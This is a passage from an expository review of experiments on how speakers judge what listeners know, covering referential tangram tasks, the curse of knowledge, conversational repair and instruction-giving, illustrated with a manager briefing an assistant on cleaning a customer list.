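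One postcard could be enough for the director and the matcher to tell whether their partner knows New York. If the director says "the Flatiron Building" and the matcher knows it, the matcher says "okay" and moves the card, and the director can carry on using names. If the matcher asks "is that the thin one?", the name alone wasn't enough to identify the card, and the director can start describing what is in the pictures. The director's words can be revealing too. Someone who says "a sort of wedge-shaped building, with traffic on both sides" probably doesn't know what it is called, and a New Yorker on the other side of the screen can supply the name.

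When experts were paired with novices, they supplied names as they went along, and the novices learned them, which made later references more efficient. If a director says "the Flatiron Building, the thin wedge-shaped one", the name doesn't help a novice in the first round, but it may be all the pair needs by the third. The speaker finds out what the listener knows through the conversation, but the listener also learns from it, so the speaker's partner model can go out of date within minutes. A director who decided at the start that the matcher was a novice, and then stopped checking, would soon be explaining buildings that the matcher could name.

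It helped these pairs that they could interrupt each other, that the same pictures kept coming back, and that somebody in the room might know the landmarks' names. Srinivas and colleagues ruled out conversation by having 48 people type descriptions of a marked object for a listener that was really a computer program and never replied in words. For half of the participants, the program understood every spatial expression. For the other half, it had the same gap as the children, and if a description relied only on "left" or "right", it chose at random between the target and an identical object elsewhere in the picture. Nobody told the participants about the gap, but after each description they saw which object the listener had chosen.

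The researchers counted how often people relied on "left" or "right" with no other spatial expression to help:

| Part of the experiment | Listener with no gap | Listener who did not understand left and right |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 69% | 57% |
| Second third | 71% | 47% |
| Last third | 73% | 42% |

People were already adjusting in the first third, about 43 descriptions, of which 12 failed for the average participant with the weaker listener. Srinivas and colleagues call this rapid, which seems fair given how little information the participants had. But the adjustment was slower than with the New York postcards, and it remained incomplete. Even in the last third, two in five descriptions depended on words that gave the listener no better than an even chance.

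Part of the trouble must be that the listener guessed right half the time, which made the description seem to have worked. When it was given "the circle on the left" and picked the wrong circle, the speaker couldn't tell from that choice alone what had failed. The listener might have been careless, or the speaker might have typed the wrong word. A human matcher could have ended the confusion in one turn by asking which side the speaker meant by "left".

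How much people changed also depended on what else they could say. When the target was inside a box, many switched to "the circle in the box". When it differed from the other object only in its position along a row, they changed less, although "the first circle" or "the last circle" would have worked in every picture. Srinivas and colleagues reproduced this pattern closely without assuming that people thought the listener had trouble with horizontal position in general. They estimated how much people normally like each type of expression, partly from the descriptions written for the listener with no gap, and then added one fixed penalty for "left" and "right". People rarely say "first" or "last" about pictures like these, so a modest penalty on "left" wasn't enough to make them start.

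A speaker can learn that a listener doesn't understand a word and keep using it because the alternative doesn't come naturally. A manager who sees that "dedupe" has puzzled the assistant can easily say "remove the duplicates". Some office shorthand is harder to replace, especially for someone who has used nothing else for ten years.

### A new partner who was there before

Speakers sometimes have to guess what a new listener picked up from the speaker's earlier conversation with someone else. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, tested this with 12 tangrams. A director and a first partner arranged the figures six times, and then the director repeated the task six times with a second partner. Over the first six rounds, the average time fell from 340 seconds to 49, as the pairs agreed on ways of seeing the figures. In an example from an earlier study, a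 figure that began as "someone that looks like they're trying to climb stairs" had become "stair climber" by the sixth round. The change of partner matters because these short labels work only for people who know what they refer to.

The second partner had spent the first conversation in one of four ways, with eight groups of three students in each condition. Some had sat silently at the director's table, where they could see the figures. Some, with the director's knowledge, had watched the figures and listened over a video link from the next room. Others had sat two metres behind the director, where they could hear everything but not see the figures. The rest had been in another room doing something unrelated.

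| Where the second partner had been | Director's words per figure, last round with first partner | Director's words per figure, first round with second partner | Figures the director introduced as already familiar to the second partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the director's table | 8.8 | 15.4 | 86% |
| Watching by video | 11.3 | 22.6 | 50% |
| Behind the director, unable to see the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 | 18% |
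| In another room, doing something else | 8.2 | 30.4 | 10% |

The last column counts openings such as "the stair climber" or just "stair climber", which, unlike "someone climbing stairs", assume that the listener knows which figure that is. These openings are a better measure of what directors believed than the word counts, which also depend on how well the partner responded. With partners who had sat at the table, every director used such an opening for the first figure, before the partner could show that they remembered it.

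Directors with a completely new partner did close to the opposite. They had been using labels like "stair climber" for several rounds, and these must have been the first thing that came to mind, yet they presented only one figure in ten as familiar. They also didn't try to save time by announcing labels for future use. The new partner had no reason to understand the short descriptions, and the directors went back to longer ones, then shortened them much as they had with the old partner. Practice had given them good descriptions, so they used 30 words per figure in the first round, compared with 41 in the first round with the old partner. By the second round, the difference was one word.

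The directors knew that the partners who watched on video had the same information as the partners at the table, but they assumed much less with the video partners. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark explain this by what a speaker can safely conclude from silence. Someone at the table is visibly following and is in a sense part of the conversation, so if they let a description pass, they have probably understood it, whereas someone watching from the next room may not have been paying attention. Similarly, a manager will probably give a shorter instruction to an assistant who sat in on the planning meeting than to one who watched the whole recording.

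The size of that difference calls for some caution because the researchers ran the conditions as technically separate experiments, and the video groups came from a different university from the others. Still, directors in all four conditions were about equally fast with their first partners. Unlike the people on video, the people at the table were in the same room as the directors and could make eye contact with them, and the results don't show which of these made the directors more confident.

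Directors used about 50% more words with partners who had sat behind the director and heard every description than with partners who had heard nothing, although the rounds did not take reliably longer. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark conclude that hearing the descriptions without seeing the figures was no more useful than hearing nothing, but they don't explain the extra words. One possibility is that these partners had already imagined something when they heard "the stair climber", and the director had to find out whether it looked anything like the figure on the card.

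### Writing for nobody in particular

A speaker may have no accent to go by, no history with the listener and no replies to learn from. Someone writing an instruction manual is in this position, as is anyone who writes a request before knowing who will take it on. Kutlak and colleagues collected 215 descriptions of famous people from 29 participants, who were writing for an unknown player with a single chance to guess the name. Many descriptions contained several facts that would each have been enough to identify the person. One participant described Ernest Hemingway as having written *The Old Man and the Sea*, *The Sun Also Rises*, *For Whom the Bell Tolls* and "other famous novels".

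A reader who knows all of Hemingway's books needs only one of the three titles, but giving all three makes it more likely that an unknown reader will recognize at least one. When Kutlak and colleagues tested what people knew, about 55 percent of those asked agreed that Hemingway wrote *For Whom the Bell Tolls*. If each title is familiar to 55 percent of readers, and knowing one is independent of knowing the others, then 91 percent of readers will recognize at least one. The true figure would be lower, because people who know one Hemingway novel are more likely to know the others. It would be better to combine facts that different sorts of people know.

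The same test shows that facts that single a person out tend to be less well known, so a writer who can't check with the reader often needs to give several. Everyone asked knew that Hemingway was an American writer, which describes thousands of people, but only a quarter knew that he was born in Oak Park.

Kutlak and colleagues suggest only that people "perhaps" added facts because they didn't know what the reader knew. This caution is justified, because the study had no comparison group writing for a reader whose knowledge was clear. People also add unnecessary words, as in "the small blue pin", when the listener sees the same things they do, and some of the extra facts in the study may come from the same habit. The curtain experiment is much stronger evidence that doubt itself makes people say more.

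There is better evidence that writing this way works. Kutlak and colleagues built a program that favors facts that are both widely known and unusual, and stops adding them based on how many web pages still match the description. Readers identified more people from its descriptions than from those of a standard program, which stops as soon as its facts fit only one person in the database. The two programs also chose facts differently, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from redundancy.

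The program estimated how well known a fact was by counting the web pages that mentioned it together with the person's name. Those counts had a correlation of 0.73 with the share of people who knew the fact. In an earlier study by Fussell and Krauss, people's estimates of what others knew had an average correlation of 0.67 with what those others did know. The two studies used different kinds of correlation, so the figures can't be compared directly. Both suggest that a guess about what a community knows can be fairly good. They are weaker evidence about any one member, who may not have heard of even a writer as famous as Hemingway.

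### Knowing when to adjust

The subtitle of Horton and Gerrig's 2002 paper, "Knowing when and knowing how to adjust utterances to addressees", makes a distinction that matters for interpreting all of these results. Speakers may be able to explain something to a newcomer and still not do it, because it hasn't occurred to them that this listener needs it. Finding no adjustment in an experiment therefore doesn't show that people are unable to adjust.

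Most of the speakers described here had an obvious reason to adjust. Curtains appeared on the screen, a man said he was from out of town, or a new partner replaced the first. The people describing objects to the listener who didn't understand "left" had no such clear signal. They had to notice a pattern in its mistakes, and they had adjusted only partly by the end of 128 descriptions. The manager with the customer list is in a worse position, because the finished list may be the first sign of trouble.

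The manager also gets far less practice with any one listener. A director in the tangram experiment placed 72 figures with each partner and usually discovered a misunderstanding within seconds. A manager who assigns a week's work may get feedback only once, at the end, when it is hard to tell which sentence in the instructions caused the problem.

In nearly all of these experiments, the listener only had to pick out an object, so speakers who were unsure of the listener could adjust only their description. They never had to decide whether to give the listener an easier card or place the card themselves.

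## Experiments on how speakers misjudge their listeners

Many misunderstandings occur without a curtain, an accent or a new partner to remind the speaker that the listener may need more explanation. A speaker who knows something the listener doesn't can fail to notice how much an instruction depends on it, and so not think to explain further. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. For example, a manager who has been thinking about Friday's mailing all week can reread "clean up the customer list" and find nothing missing.

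### Mentioning what only the speaker can see

In Horton and Keysar's 1996 experiment, speakers made an egocentric error if they called a triangle "big" when only they could see the smaller one. A University of Edinburgh teaching page reports that speakers with unlimited time said "big" only when the listener could also see the smaller triangle. Under time pressure, what the listener could see no longer affected what speakers said.

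Horton and Keysar proposed that people first plan a description from their own point of view and then, if they have time, check it against the listener's. In their experiment, unhurried speakers were able to leave out what the listener couldn't see, but hurried speakers did so less, which suggests that it takes effort.

The mistake was harmless, though, because a listener who sees only one triangle will choose it whether or not the speaker calls it big. Speakers in a hurry therefore had little to lose by skipping the check. They might have been more careful if a bad description had led the listener to choose the wrong object.

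In 2012, Wardlow Lane and Liersch offered speakers points or cash for keeping the hidden object secret. Saying "big" would hint at that object, but the reward made speakers more likely to say it. This is a special case, because trying to keep a secret probably keeps it in mind, but it shows that wanting to allow for the listener isn't always enough.

### Expecting to be understood

Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, asked people to say ambiguous sentences while trying to convey one particular meaning. In "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle," for example, either person could be on the bicycle. The speakers then estimated whether the listener had understood them, and they overestimated how often the listener had.

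Knowing which meaning is right, and therefore hearing it in the sentence, can't be the only reason speakers overestimate how well they did. Keysar and Henly also tested overhearers who knew what the speaker meant, and these people did not systematically overestimate the speaker's success. According to the University of Chicago Chronicle, Keysar thinks speakers have an illusion of control, like people who feel that a lottery ticket is more likely to win if they picked the numbers themselves.

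Even after a warning, speakers overestimated their success because they thought their intonation had made the meaning clear. They did so more when the grammar was ambiguous than when a single word had two meanings. Henly attributes this difference to speakers realizing that tone of voice couldn't settle the meaning of a word. On this account, speakers recognized ambiguity but relied too much on intonation, which only sometimes resolves it. The result also suggests that a manager checking whether an instruction is clear could ask a colleague who already knows the intended meaning. That colleague may judge its clarity better than the manager can, though a newcomer would be a better test.

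Email removes intonation, and senders in one experiment barely allowed for its loss. In *Egocentrism over e-mail*, Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005) had people send a partner sarcastic and serious statements, either in writing or as voice recordings. Senders expected the partner to recognize the tone about 78 percent of the time. Partners who heard the recordings came close to that, but those who read the emails were right only 56 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

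Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs and predict how often listeners would name them. The tappers expected listeners to name about half the songs, but listeners named only 3 out of 120. Bernstein, Wilson and colleagues (2012) point out that Newton never published the study, so it works better as an illustration than as evidence.

Chang and colleagues found a similar gap in 2010 when they studied hospital interns handing over patients at the end of a shift. For 60 percent of patients, the incoming and departing interns did not pick the same information as most important, yet the interns thought the handovers were good. The incoming intern may have heard every fact but ranked them differently, which is easy to miss because nothing in the conversation sounds wrong. An assistant could likewise remember that the manager mentioned both duplicates and dead addresses,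 but spend the week on the duplicates when the manager cared more about the dead addresses.

### Partners who seem familiar

Savitsky and colleagues found in 2011 that speakers overestimated how well they had communicated, and did so more with close friends than with strangers. Friends usually do understand more than strangers, but the difference is smaller than speakers assume.

A 2007 experiment by Wu and Keysar suggests how speakers come to misjudge their listeners. Pairs learned names for 24 unfamiliar shapes. In one group, the partners learned 18 of the names together, and in the other only 6. The speaker learned the rest alone. Speakers used names more often when the listener knew them, so they were keeping track of the listener's knowledge to some extent. But they also used more names overall if the pair had learned most of them together. Sharing most of the names seems to have made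 speakers less careful about the ones the listener didn't know.

Heller, Gorman and Tanenhaus replied in 2012 that a speaker who uses a name the listener doesn't know may still realize that the listener doesn't know it. They found that speakers phrased their descriptions differently depending on whether the listener knew the name. Someone who says "the Flatiron Building, that's the thin one" uses an unfamiliar name but doesn't assume the listener will recognize it. An experimenter who counts only whether the name appeared would score this as an egocentric error.

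Listeners can be overconfident for a similar reason. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of a speaker's intent more in Spanish than in Northern Jiangsu Chinese. Mandarin speakers showed the reverse, so the effect can't come from one of the languages being easier to follow. Hearing the language closer to their own made people more confident, and the added confidence accounted for the overestimate. Listeners who wrongly think they understand have no reason to ask a question, and to the speaker they appear to be following.

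A speaker who doesn't know the listener therefore has one advantage in knowing that there is something to find out. A manager is more likely to misjudge a new assistant who uses the office's vocabulary and seems like the previous one.

### Experts and beginners

Most of these errors concern what a listener knows or understands. *The curse of expertise* (Hinds, 1999) comes closer to testing how people misjudge what a listener can do. Hinds asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task. Those with more expertise underestimated the time more. People with intermediate experience may be the best judges of beginners.

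Hinds also tried to improve the experts' predictions. OpenSesame, a training company, describes two of the attempts. In one, experts recalled learning the skill themselves. In the other, they read a list of difficulties that beginners commonly have. Neither improved their predictions. The list's failure is more surprising, because it supplied information the experts might have forgotten. Perhaps they could see where beginners get stuck but not how long they stay stuck. A manager who makes this mistake may set a deadline that only another expert could meet, and then conclude that the assistant is incompetent.

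Experts can still be good at judging which things are harder than others. *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* distinguishes calibration, which is whether estimates are right overall, from resolution, which is whether they separate what many people know from what few know. The earlier finding that people's estimates correlate well with what others know is evidence only of resolution. A teacher could rank ten topics perfectly by difficulty and still expect too much of the class on all ten.

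Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues (2018), in *When teaching breaks down*, tried to find out what teachers get wrong. They showed 20 people a machine that lit up whenever two particular blocks, B and E, were both on it, regardless of any other blocks. These teachers then chose examples for learners who knew nothing about the machine, each showing some blocks and whether the machine was on. They had to give at least three examples and gave 8.2 on average. They rated their confidence that a learner would work out the rule at an average of 6.05 on a seven-point scale, and nobody gave a rating below 5.

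Ten learners saw each set of examples and then judged all 31 possible combinations of blocks. Only half of the 200 learners made at most one mistake. The other half were right 70.6 percent of the time, which Aboody and colleagues take as a sign of partial learning. That seems generous, because the machine stays off for 23 of the 31 combinations, so a learner who understood nothing and always answered "off" would have scored 74 percent.

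Of the learners who missed the rule, 42 understood that some combination of blocks was responsible but named the wrong one. The other 45 were thinking about something else, such as the distance between the blocks or whether the letters spelled an English word.

To test whether the examples were at fault, Aboody and colleagues gave them to a simulated learner that started with a fixed list of possible rules. When the list held 30 simple rules, such as "B and E" or "B or E", the learner found the right rule from the examples of 15 of the 20 teachers. When it held 120 rules, including mixtures such as "B, and either E or C", the learner succeeded with the examples of only 5 teachers. Most of the examples were good enough for a learner considering only the rules the teacher had in mind, but they didn't rule out enough alternatives for a learner considering more.

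A second experiment used the same examples with 200 new learners, who first saw two other machines that also worked by combinations of blocks. After this introduction, 75 percent described the rule correctly, up from 52 percent. The number who were thinking about the wrong kind of thing fell from 45 to 7, but the number who named the wrong blocks hardly changed, at 39.

The teachers couldn't use words, so they couldn't just say "put B and E on top", as anyone allowed to speak would have done. But real instructions often include examples whose point is obvious only to the person who chose them. If the manager shows the assistant three entries to remove, all three may be inactive customers who are also German. The manager sees only that they are inactive, but the assistant can't tell which trait matters, and a fourth inactive German customer won't help.

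### Starting from one's own view

Many researchers explain these errors by anchoring and adjustment. In 2004, Epley and colleagues proposed that people taking another person's perspective start from their own view, because it comes to mind easily, then adjust towards the other person's until the result seems good enough. Since each adjustment takes effort, they tend to stop too soon.

Suppose the manager first thinks the assistant is certain to understand. The manager lowers the estimate to 90 percent because the assistant is new, then to 80 percent after remembering that nobody has mentioned the mailing, and stops there because that feels about right. If the true figure is 50 percent, both adjustments were in the right direction, but the estimate is still 30 points too high.

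Anchoring fits Horton and Keysar's result, because speakers in a hurry have less time to adjust. It also explains other findings that Hawkins and colleagues mention, such as people making more egocentric errors when they have something else to keep in mind. But it doesn't explain the overhearers' judgments in Keysar and Henly's experiment as well. The overhearers also knew the intended meaning and should have started from it, yet they didn't systematically overestimate.

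Several eye-tracking studies have found that people are sensitive to what the other person can see from the earliest moments of interpreting a sentence. This is also a problem for the idea that people begin with their own view, since the influence of that view should then be strongest at the start. A rival account therefore holds that people consider both views at once and give each some weight. Assuming that people weight the two about equally fits some earlier results better than assuming they use either view alone.

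Both accounts predict that people won't fully adopt the listener's view, so finding this doesn't support one over the other. Hawkins and colleagues' own model, in which people save effort by giving less weight to the other person's view, combines elements of both.

### Shortening for the speaker or for the listener

People usually shorten a story when they tell it a second time. They may do this because the listener has heard it before, or just because it is easier for them. Experimenters can separate these explanations by having the speaker repeat the story to someone new.

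Theories differ on how much speakers adapt to their listeners in advance. In one, speakers keep track of what the listener knows and speak as clearly as that requires. In another, they rely on their own knowledge and revise only when the listener shows that something has gone wrong. In a third, they may consider the listener when choosing words, but they pronounce those words according to what they themselves know.

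In 2000, Bard and colleagues used recordings of people giving directions to compare how intelligible an expression was when a speaker first used it and when the same speaker repeated it to a second listener. The repeated expression was less intelligible, at least when the two people couldn't see each other, even though it was new to the second listener. Bard and colleagues concluded that speakers do not use the listener's knowledge to guide pronunciation.

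Galati and Brennan (2010), in *Attenuating information in spoken communication*, object that this comparison lacks a control in which speakers repeat themselves to the same person. Without recordings of this, researchers cannot tell whether speakers slur a repeated expression a little with a new listener and much more with the same one. That pattern would mean that both the speaker's knowledge and the listener's matter.

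Galati and Brennan had 20 speakers watch a Road Runner cartoon and tell the story three times, twice to one listener and once to another. Half told it to the new listener second and half last. The researchers divided the story into 85 events. Speakers mentioned about two more of these to a new listener than to someone hearing the story again, and used almost one more word for each event. Retellings to a new listener were not reliably shorter than the first telling.

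The speakers seem to have shortened the story for the listener. Two things weaken the conclusion that they did nothing for their own convenience. The experimenters had asked them to give as much detail as possible every time, which would discourage anyone from leaving things out to save effort. And with 20 speakers, the margin of error allows for a difference of one event in either direction, half the size of the effect that Galati and Brennan found.

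Forty other people then rated, on a five-point scale, how clearly the speakers had pronounced the same expressions in each telling. The averages were 3.63 for the first telling, 3.38 for a retelling to the same person and 3.67 for a retelling to someone new. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Bard and colleagues' conclusion. The finding is less certain than the results for content, because the difference was only marginally reliable across the 24 expressions and the speakers did not change how long they took to say the words.

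Galati and Brennan suggest that speakers can adjust this easily when they need only one simple fact about the listener, such as whether the listener has heard the story. They call this a "one-bit" partner model. It helps reconcile their results with the errors described above, since speakers did well when they had to remember a yes or a no and worse when they had to imagine how a sentence would sound to somebody else. The manager can easily remember whether the assistant was at the meeting, but it is harder to predict how the assistant will interpret "clean up".

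### Errors that the experiment helped to cause

Some of the highest error rates come from experiments in which the speaker followed a script. In a 2003 study by Keysar, Lin and Barr, listeners moved objects around a grid for a speaker who couldn't see some of them. The speaker might ask for "the tape" when both people could see a cassette tape but only the listener could see a roll of sticky tape. A listener who considered the speaker's view would move the cassette.

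Hawkins and colleagues repeated this study online in their second experiment, with 116 pairs. Some speakers had to use the original wording for the critical objects, while others wrote their own. Listeners given the scripted wording chose the hidden object 51 percent of the time, which reproduces the original finding with an error rate that is, if anything, higher. Listeners given the speakers' own wording chose it 20 percent of the time. These speakers wrote descriptions such as "the clear audio cassette tape" even though they could see only one tape. Independent judges found that the scripted words fitted the hidden object at least as well as the intended one, while the speakers' own words fitted the intended object better.

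Hawkins and colleagues argue that listeners expect speakers to take this trouble and therefore pay less attention to the speaker's view, which leads to mistakes when a script prevents the speaker from being helpful. Most of the difference has a simpler explanation. A listener who hears "audio cassette" would not choose a roll of sticky tape, even without considering the speaker's view. The experiment shows that speakers' extra words protect listeners from mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that listeners had been relying on those words.

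Extra words didn't always help. Three of the eight sets of objects produced most of the remaining errors, and the worst set contained two brushes so alike that almost any description fitted both. Speakers had made an effort, but they didn't know which detail would matter.

Another egocentric effect also appears smaller than first reported. In the original study, adults predicted where a person with a false belief would look for an object. Their own knowledge of where the object was influenced their predictions, particularly when it seemed plausible that the person would look there. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) ran seven large experiments to check this finding and found an effect in the same direction, but estimated its true size at less than half the original. The tendency therefore seems real, but the early studies are a poor guide to its size.

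### What feedback corrects

In Hawkins and colleagues' second experiment, when listeners moved the wrong object, it went back to its place and they had to try again. Their error rate fell from 43 percent on the first critical instruction to 30 percent on the fourth. The researchers think listeners learned to pay more attention to what the speaker could see. But these figures combine the scripted and unscripted pairs, and listeners may also have got used to the grid.

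Feedback helps less when the listener's mistake is hard to see. Aboody and colleagues describe a 2004 study by Chi and colleagues in which college students taught eighth graders about the circulatory system for one and a half to two hours. Tutors and students could ask each other questions throughout. The tutors still overestimated how much their students knew afterwards, and during the lesson they sometimes failed to notice or correct a misunderstanding.

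A speaker can see a wrong block or a wrong tape at once, but a student who has misunderstood the heart can seem to follow for an hour. People who wrongly think they understand will usually answer yes to "Does that make sense?" The manager would learn more by checking the assistant's first twenty cleaned entries before the assistant starts on the other 40,000.

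## How listeners deal with incomplete instructions

A listener can make up for a poor instruction in several ways. An assistant who hears only "clean up the customer list" can ask which list the manager means, merge two records and see whether the manager objects, or settle on the most likely meaning without saying anything. Researchers know most about cases where the speaker is there to answer.

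### Agreeing on a description

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, treat a description as something two people settle together. The speaker presents a phrase, such as "the dog that just barked", and the listener can accept it with a nod or an "okay". Often the listener just lets the conversation continue, which both people take as acceptance. If the listener doesn't accept the phrase, one of them corrects it, adds to it or replaces it, and the listener judges the new version. This goes on until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their purpose.

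They studied this process with eight pairs of students, using the six-round, 12-tangram task that Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark later extended by adding a second partner. Here too, long descriptions shrank to short labels. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and their speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one.

The matchers often helped the directors describe the figures. In the first round, they asked for more detail on 36 percent of placements. On 37 percent, they suggested a detail and asked the director to confirm it. For example, a matcher who heard about a man reading a book asked whether he was "kind of standing up". On 10 percent, they offered a different description. One director saw a person carrying something, or perhaps an upside-down hat, and the matcher asked if it was "the guy that's pointing to the left". The director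 agreed and used the matcher's phrase in the next round. By the sixth round, each of these responses occurred on at most 3 percent of placements. The share of figures that a pair settled with one plain phrase and an "okay" rose from 18 to 84 percent.

Directors used fewer words towards the end of each round, when only a few cards remained, which may also be because fewer figures were left to confuse. But the number of words fell by 4.6 with each successive card in the first round and by only 0.4 in the last, which suggests that pairs had come to rely on the names they had agreed. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since a director who uses eight words has few to drop, but the fall was also smaller in proportion. If it was even across the 12 cards, directors went from about 66 words on the first card to 16 on the last in the first round, and from about 10 to 6 in the last round.

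### Starting with a phrase that isn't enough

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs propose that speaker and listener minimise their joint effort, meaning all the work both do from the first attempt at a description until they accept one. Older theories assumed that speakers minimise their own effort by using the shortest phrase that singles out the object. A more careful first phrase is likely to need less repair, but the extra care is wasted if a quick reply would have fixed the problem with less effort.

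A speaker might begin with a phrase they know to be inadequate. Sometimes they can't think of the right words in time, so they say "what's-his-name" to keep the sentence going until they can. Sometimes the full description would be too much to take in at once, so they give it in instalments. In a study by Cohen, one person telling another how to assemble a water pump said to put a part over "the hole on the side of that tube". After the listener said "yeah", the speaker added that it was the hole nearest the top.

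A speaker may also not know what the listener will recognise. In a recorded conversation that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs quote, someone mentioned "the Fords" with a rising tone and got no reply. The speaker tried "Mrs. Holmes Ford", then "the cellist", and the listener then knew who it was. A listener who knew the Fords could have stopped the speaker at "the Fords". The speaker didn't have to guess in advance how much this listener knew, because the listener's silence showed that more was needed.

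A manager in the same room as an assistant can check that the assistant knows which list to use by saying "the customer list, the newsletter one?" and waiting for a nod. In an email, the same description could delay the work by half a day if the assistant doesn't know which list that is.

The principle is hard to test from the tangram task alone. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs counted words and turns, but they had no separate measure of effort, so they could not check whether pairs had minimized it. They did predict which kinds of phrase people should prefer, and the students' choices mostly matched those predictions.

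### Who starts a repair and who finishes it

*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) uses recordings of everyday talk to distinguish who points out a problem from who fixes it. The speaker or the listener can do either, but speakers usually do both themselves, often within the same sentence ("this year, I mean this quarter").

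One reason is that speakers get the first chance to correct themselves, either while they are still talking or in the pause just afterwards. Listeners rarely interrupt to point out a problem, and they often wait slightly longer than usual before raising it, which gives the speaker another chance. When they do raise it, they tend to show where the problem is and leave the speaker to fix it. When a man called a waitress a waiter, his friend said "Wait-er?" and he corrected himself. Similarly, an assistant who reads "remove everyone inactive since 2012" and suspects that the manager meant 2021 will probably write back "2012?"

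Schegloff and colleagues use "preference" to describe how conversation is organised, not what people want. They also noticed a possible exception to this preference, on limited evidence. Adults seem to correct children more openly, and the same may be true of anyone still learning to do something.

Colman and Healey (2011), in *The Distribution of Repair in Dialogue*, found one repair for every 36 words in a sample of ordinary British conversation. They also counted repairs in 128 dialogues from the Map Task, in which one person describes a route on a map and a follower tries to draw it on another map with some different landmarks. People made a repair about every 20 words in these dialogues. In both kinds of talk, the most common repair was a speaker changing their own words before anyone had answered.

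In the Map Task, followers more often asked for clarification and corrected their partners, while the people giving directions more often restarted and rephrased their own sentences. All the participants took both roles, so the difference can't come from some people being more inclined to ask. Followers know what they haven't understood, and the person giving directions knows what the description is supposed to convey.

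### How often people ask, and what they ask

For *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues recorded families and friends talking in 12 languages, including Mandarin, Icelandic, Siwu from Ghana and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, listeners signalled a problem with what someone had just said 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes.

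In every language studied, listeners mainly used three kinds of question. "Huh?" signals only that something went wrong, "Who?" identifies the missing part, and "She had a boy?" offers an interpretation for the speaker to confirm. Dingemanse and colleagues conclude that people choose the most specific question they can, although a listener could save effort by always saying "huh?" and making the speaker repeat everything. When nothing had interfered with hearing or attention, the estimated chance of an open question like "huh?" was only 39 percent. It rose to between 76 and 78 percent when there was noise, when people talked over each other, or when the listener was busy with something else. If the first question didn't solve the problem, the next was usually more specific.

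A specific question takes the listener longer to say, but it shortens the answer. On average, the question and answer together were about as long as the remark that had caused the trouble, although two remarks would normally be nearly twice as long as one. This is better evidence for the joint-effort principle than the tangrams, because it adds up what each person contributes. But length is only a rough measure of effort, since a short question can take some thought.

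Offering an interpretation can also expose a misunderstanding that repeating the speaker's words might miss. In a conversation that Schegloff and colleagues quote, someone said that a cousin taught at Columbia. The listener asked "Columbia?" and got a yes. The listener then asked "You mean Manhattan?", and it turned out that the speaker was talking about a university in a place called Columbia. Similarly, an assistant who asks "the customer list?" may get a yes from a manager who has a different customer list in mind. Asking "The one we use for invoices?" is more likely to reveal the difference.

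The rate of one question every 1.4 minutes is limited evidence about incomplete instructions. The conversations took place while people ate, played games or prepared food, and much of the trouble arose because listeners hadn't heard or didn't know whom someone was talking about. The rate also leaves out problems that listeners didn't notice or chose not to mention.

### What feedback is worth

In *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, Clark and Krych (2004) studied what speakers lose when they can't follow a listener's progress. Directors told builders how to assemble ten Lego models of six to eight blocks each. Only the director could see the finished model. In 14 pairs, the director could also see the builder's blocks and hands, but in another 14 pairs, a low barrier hid them. Ten more directors recorded their instructions on tape, taking as long as they liked, and ten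 builders later worked from the tapes, which they could pause and rewind.

| What the director could follow while giving instructions | Average building time per model | Models with a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The builder's speech and blocks | 90 seconds | 4% |
| The builder's speech only | 194 seconds | 5% |
| Nothing | 245 seconds | 39% |

Seeing the blocks saved time but made little difference to accuracy. Pairs who could only talk also got nearly everything right, but they had to describe what the director could otherwise have seen. On the model that Clark and Krych timed in detail, these pairs spent 21 percent of their time checking that blocks were in the right place, compared with 5 percent when the director could see the blocks. Seeing each other's faces made no measurable difference.

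When directors could see the blocks, builders often asked where a block went by holding it just above a possible spot. The director would say yes or no, usually within a second. One builder tried four places in about four seconds, and the director rejected the first three. The director never had to specify the right place in words, because the builder kept proposing places until one was right.

These exchanges also led directors to change their instructions mid-sentence. In 16 recordings that Clark and Krych examined closely, directors broke off at least 44 times in response to something the builder did, and about two-thirds of the time they never finished the sentence. The directors' words alone would seem incomplete, but the models were nearly always correct.

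Pairs who used taped instructions did much worse. The most accurate of these pairs got two models wrong, as many as the least accurate pair who could talk but not see the blocks. The least accurate pair got all ten wrong. Clark and Krych gave the same tape to another builder, who got nine wrong, so the instructions were probably at fault. Directors had unlimited time and knew that nobody could ask them anything, but many still left out something the builder needed.

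The experiment can't separate the value of the builder's questions from the value of the director noticing that something had gone wrong, because directors who made tapes had neither. They also couldn't learn from one model to the next which descriptions worked, and they were students speaking without a script. Clark and Krych point out that professional writers get no immediate feedback either but still make themselves understood, apparently because they have learned how to write and revise for absent readers. A manager who rereads and corrects a written page might therefore do better than the directors who made tapes.

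### Filling the gap without asking

Listeners often settle on what the speaker probably meant and carry on. In *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, Gibson, Tan and colleagues (2017) tested native English speakers on sentences such as "the mother gave the candle the daughter". In three experiments, which they replicated, listeners were more likely to supply the missing "to" when the speaker had a foreign accent. Gibson and colleagues think that listeners expect more errors in accented speech, which would make an accented speaker the low-fidelity partner in Wu and Cai's model. Chen and colleagues replicated the result in 2026 and extended it to people with language disorders, according to FORRT's entry on the paper in an atlas of replication studies.

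Listeners will change only so much of what they hear. Wu and Cai report that a speaker's accent affected how listeners interpreted a sentence when one small change would make it sensible, but not when it took two. Listeners also learn which mistakes to expect from a speaker. In a 2018 study by Ryskin and colleagues, people corrected written transcripts of someone's speech. Those who had seen the speaker swap words, as in "in the time of nick", were more likely to change "the oven cleaned the grandmother" to "the grandmother cleaned the oven" than those who had seen a mixture of errors.

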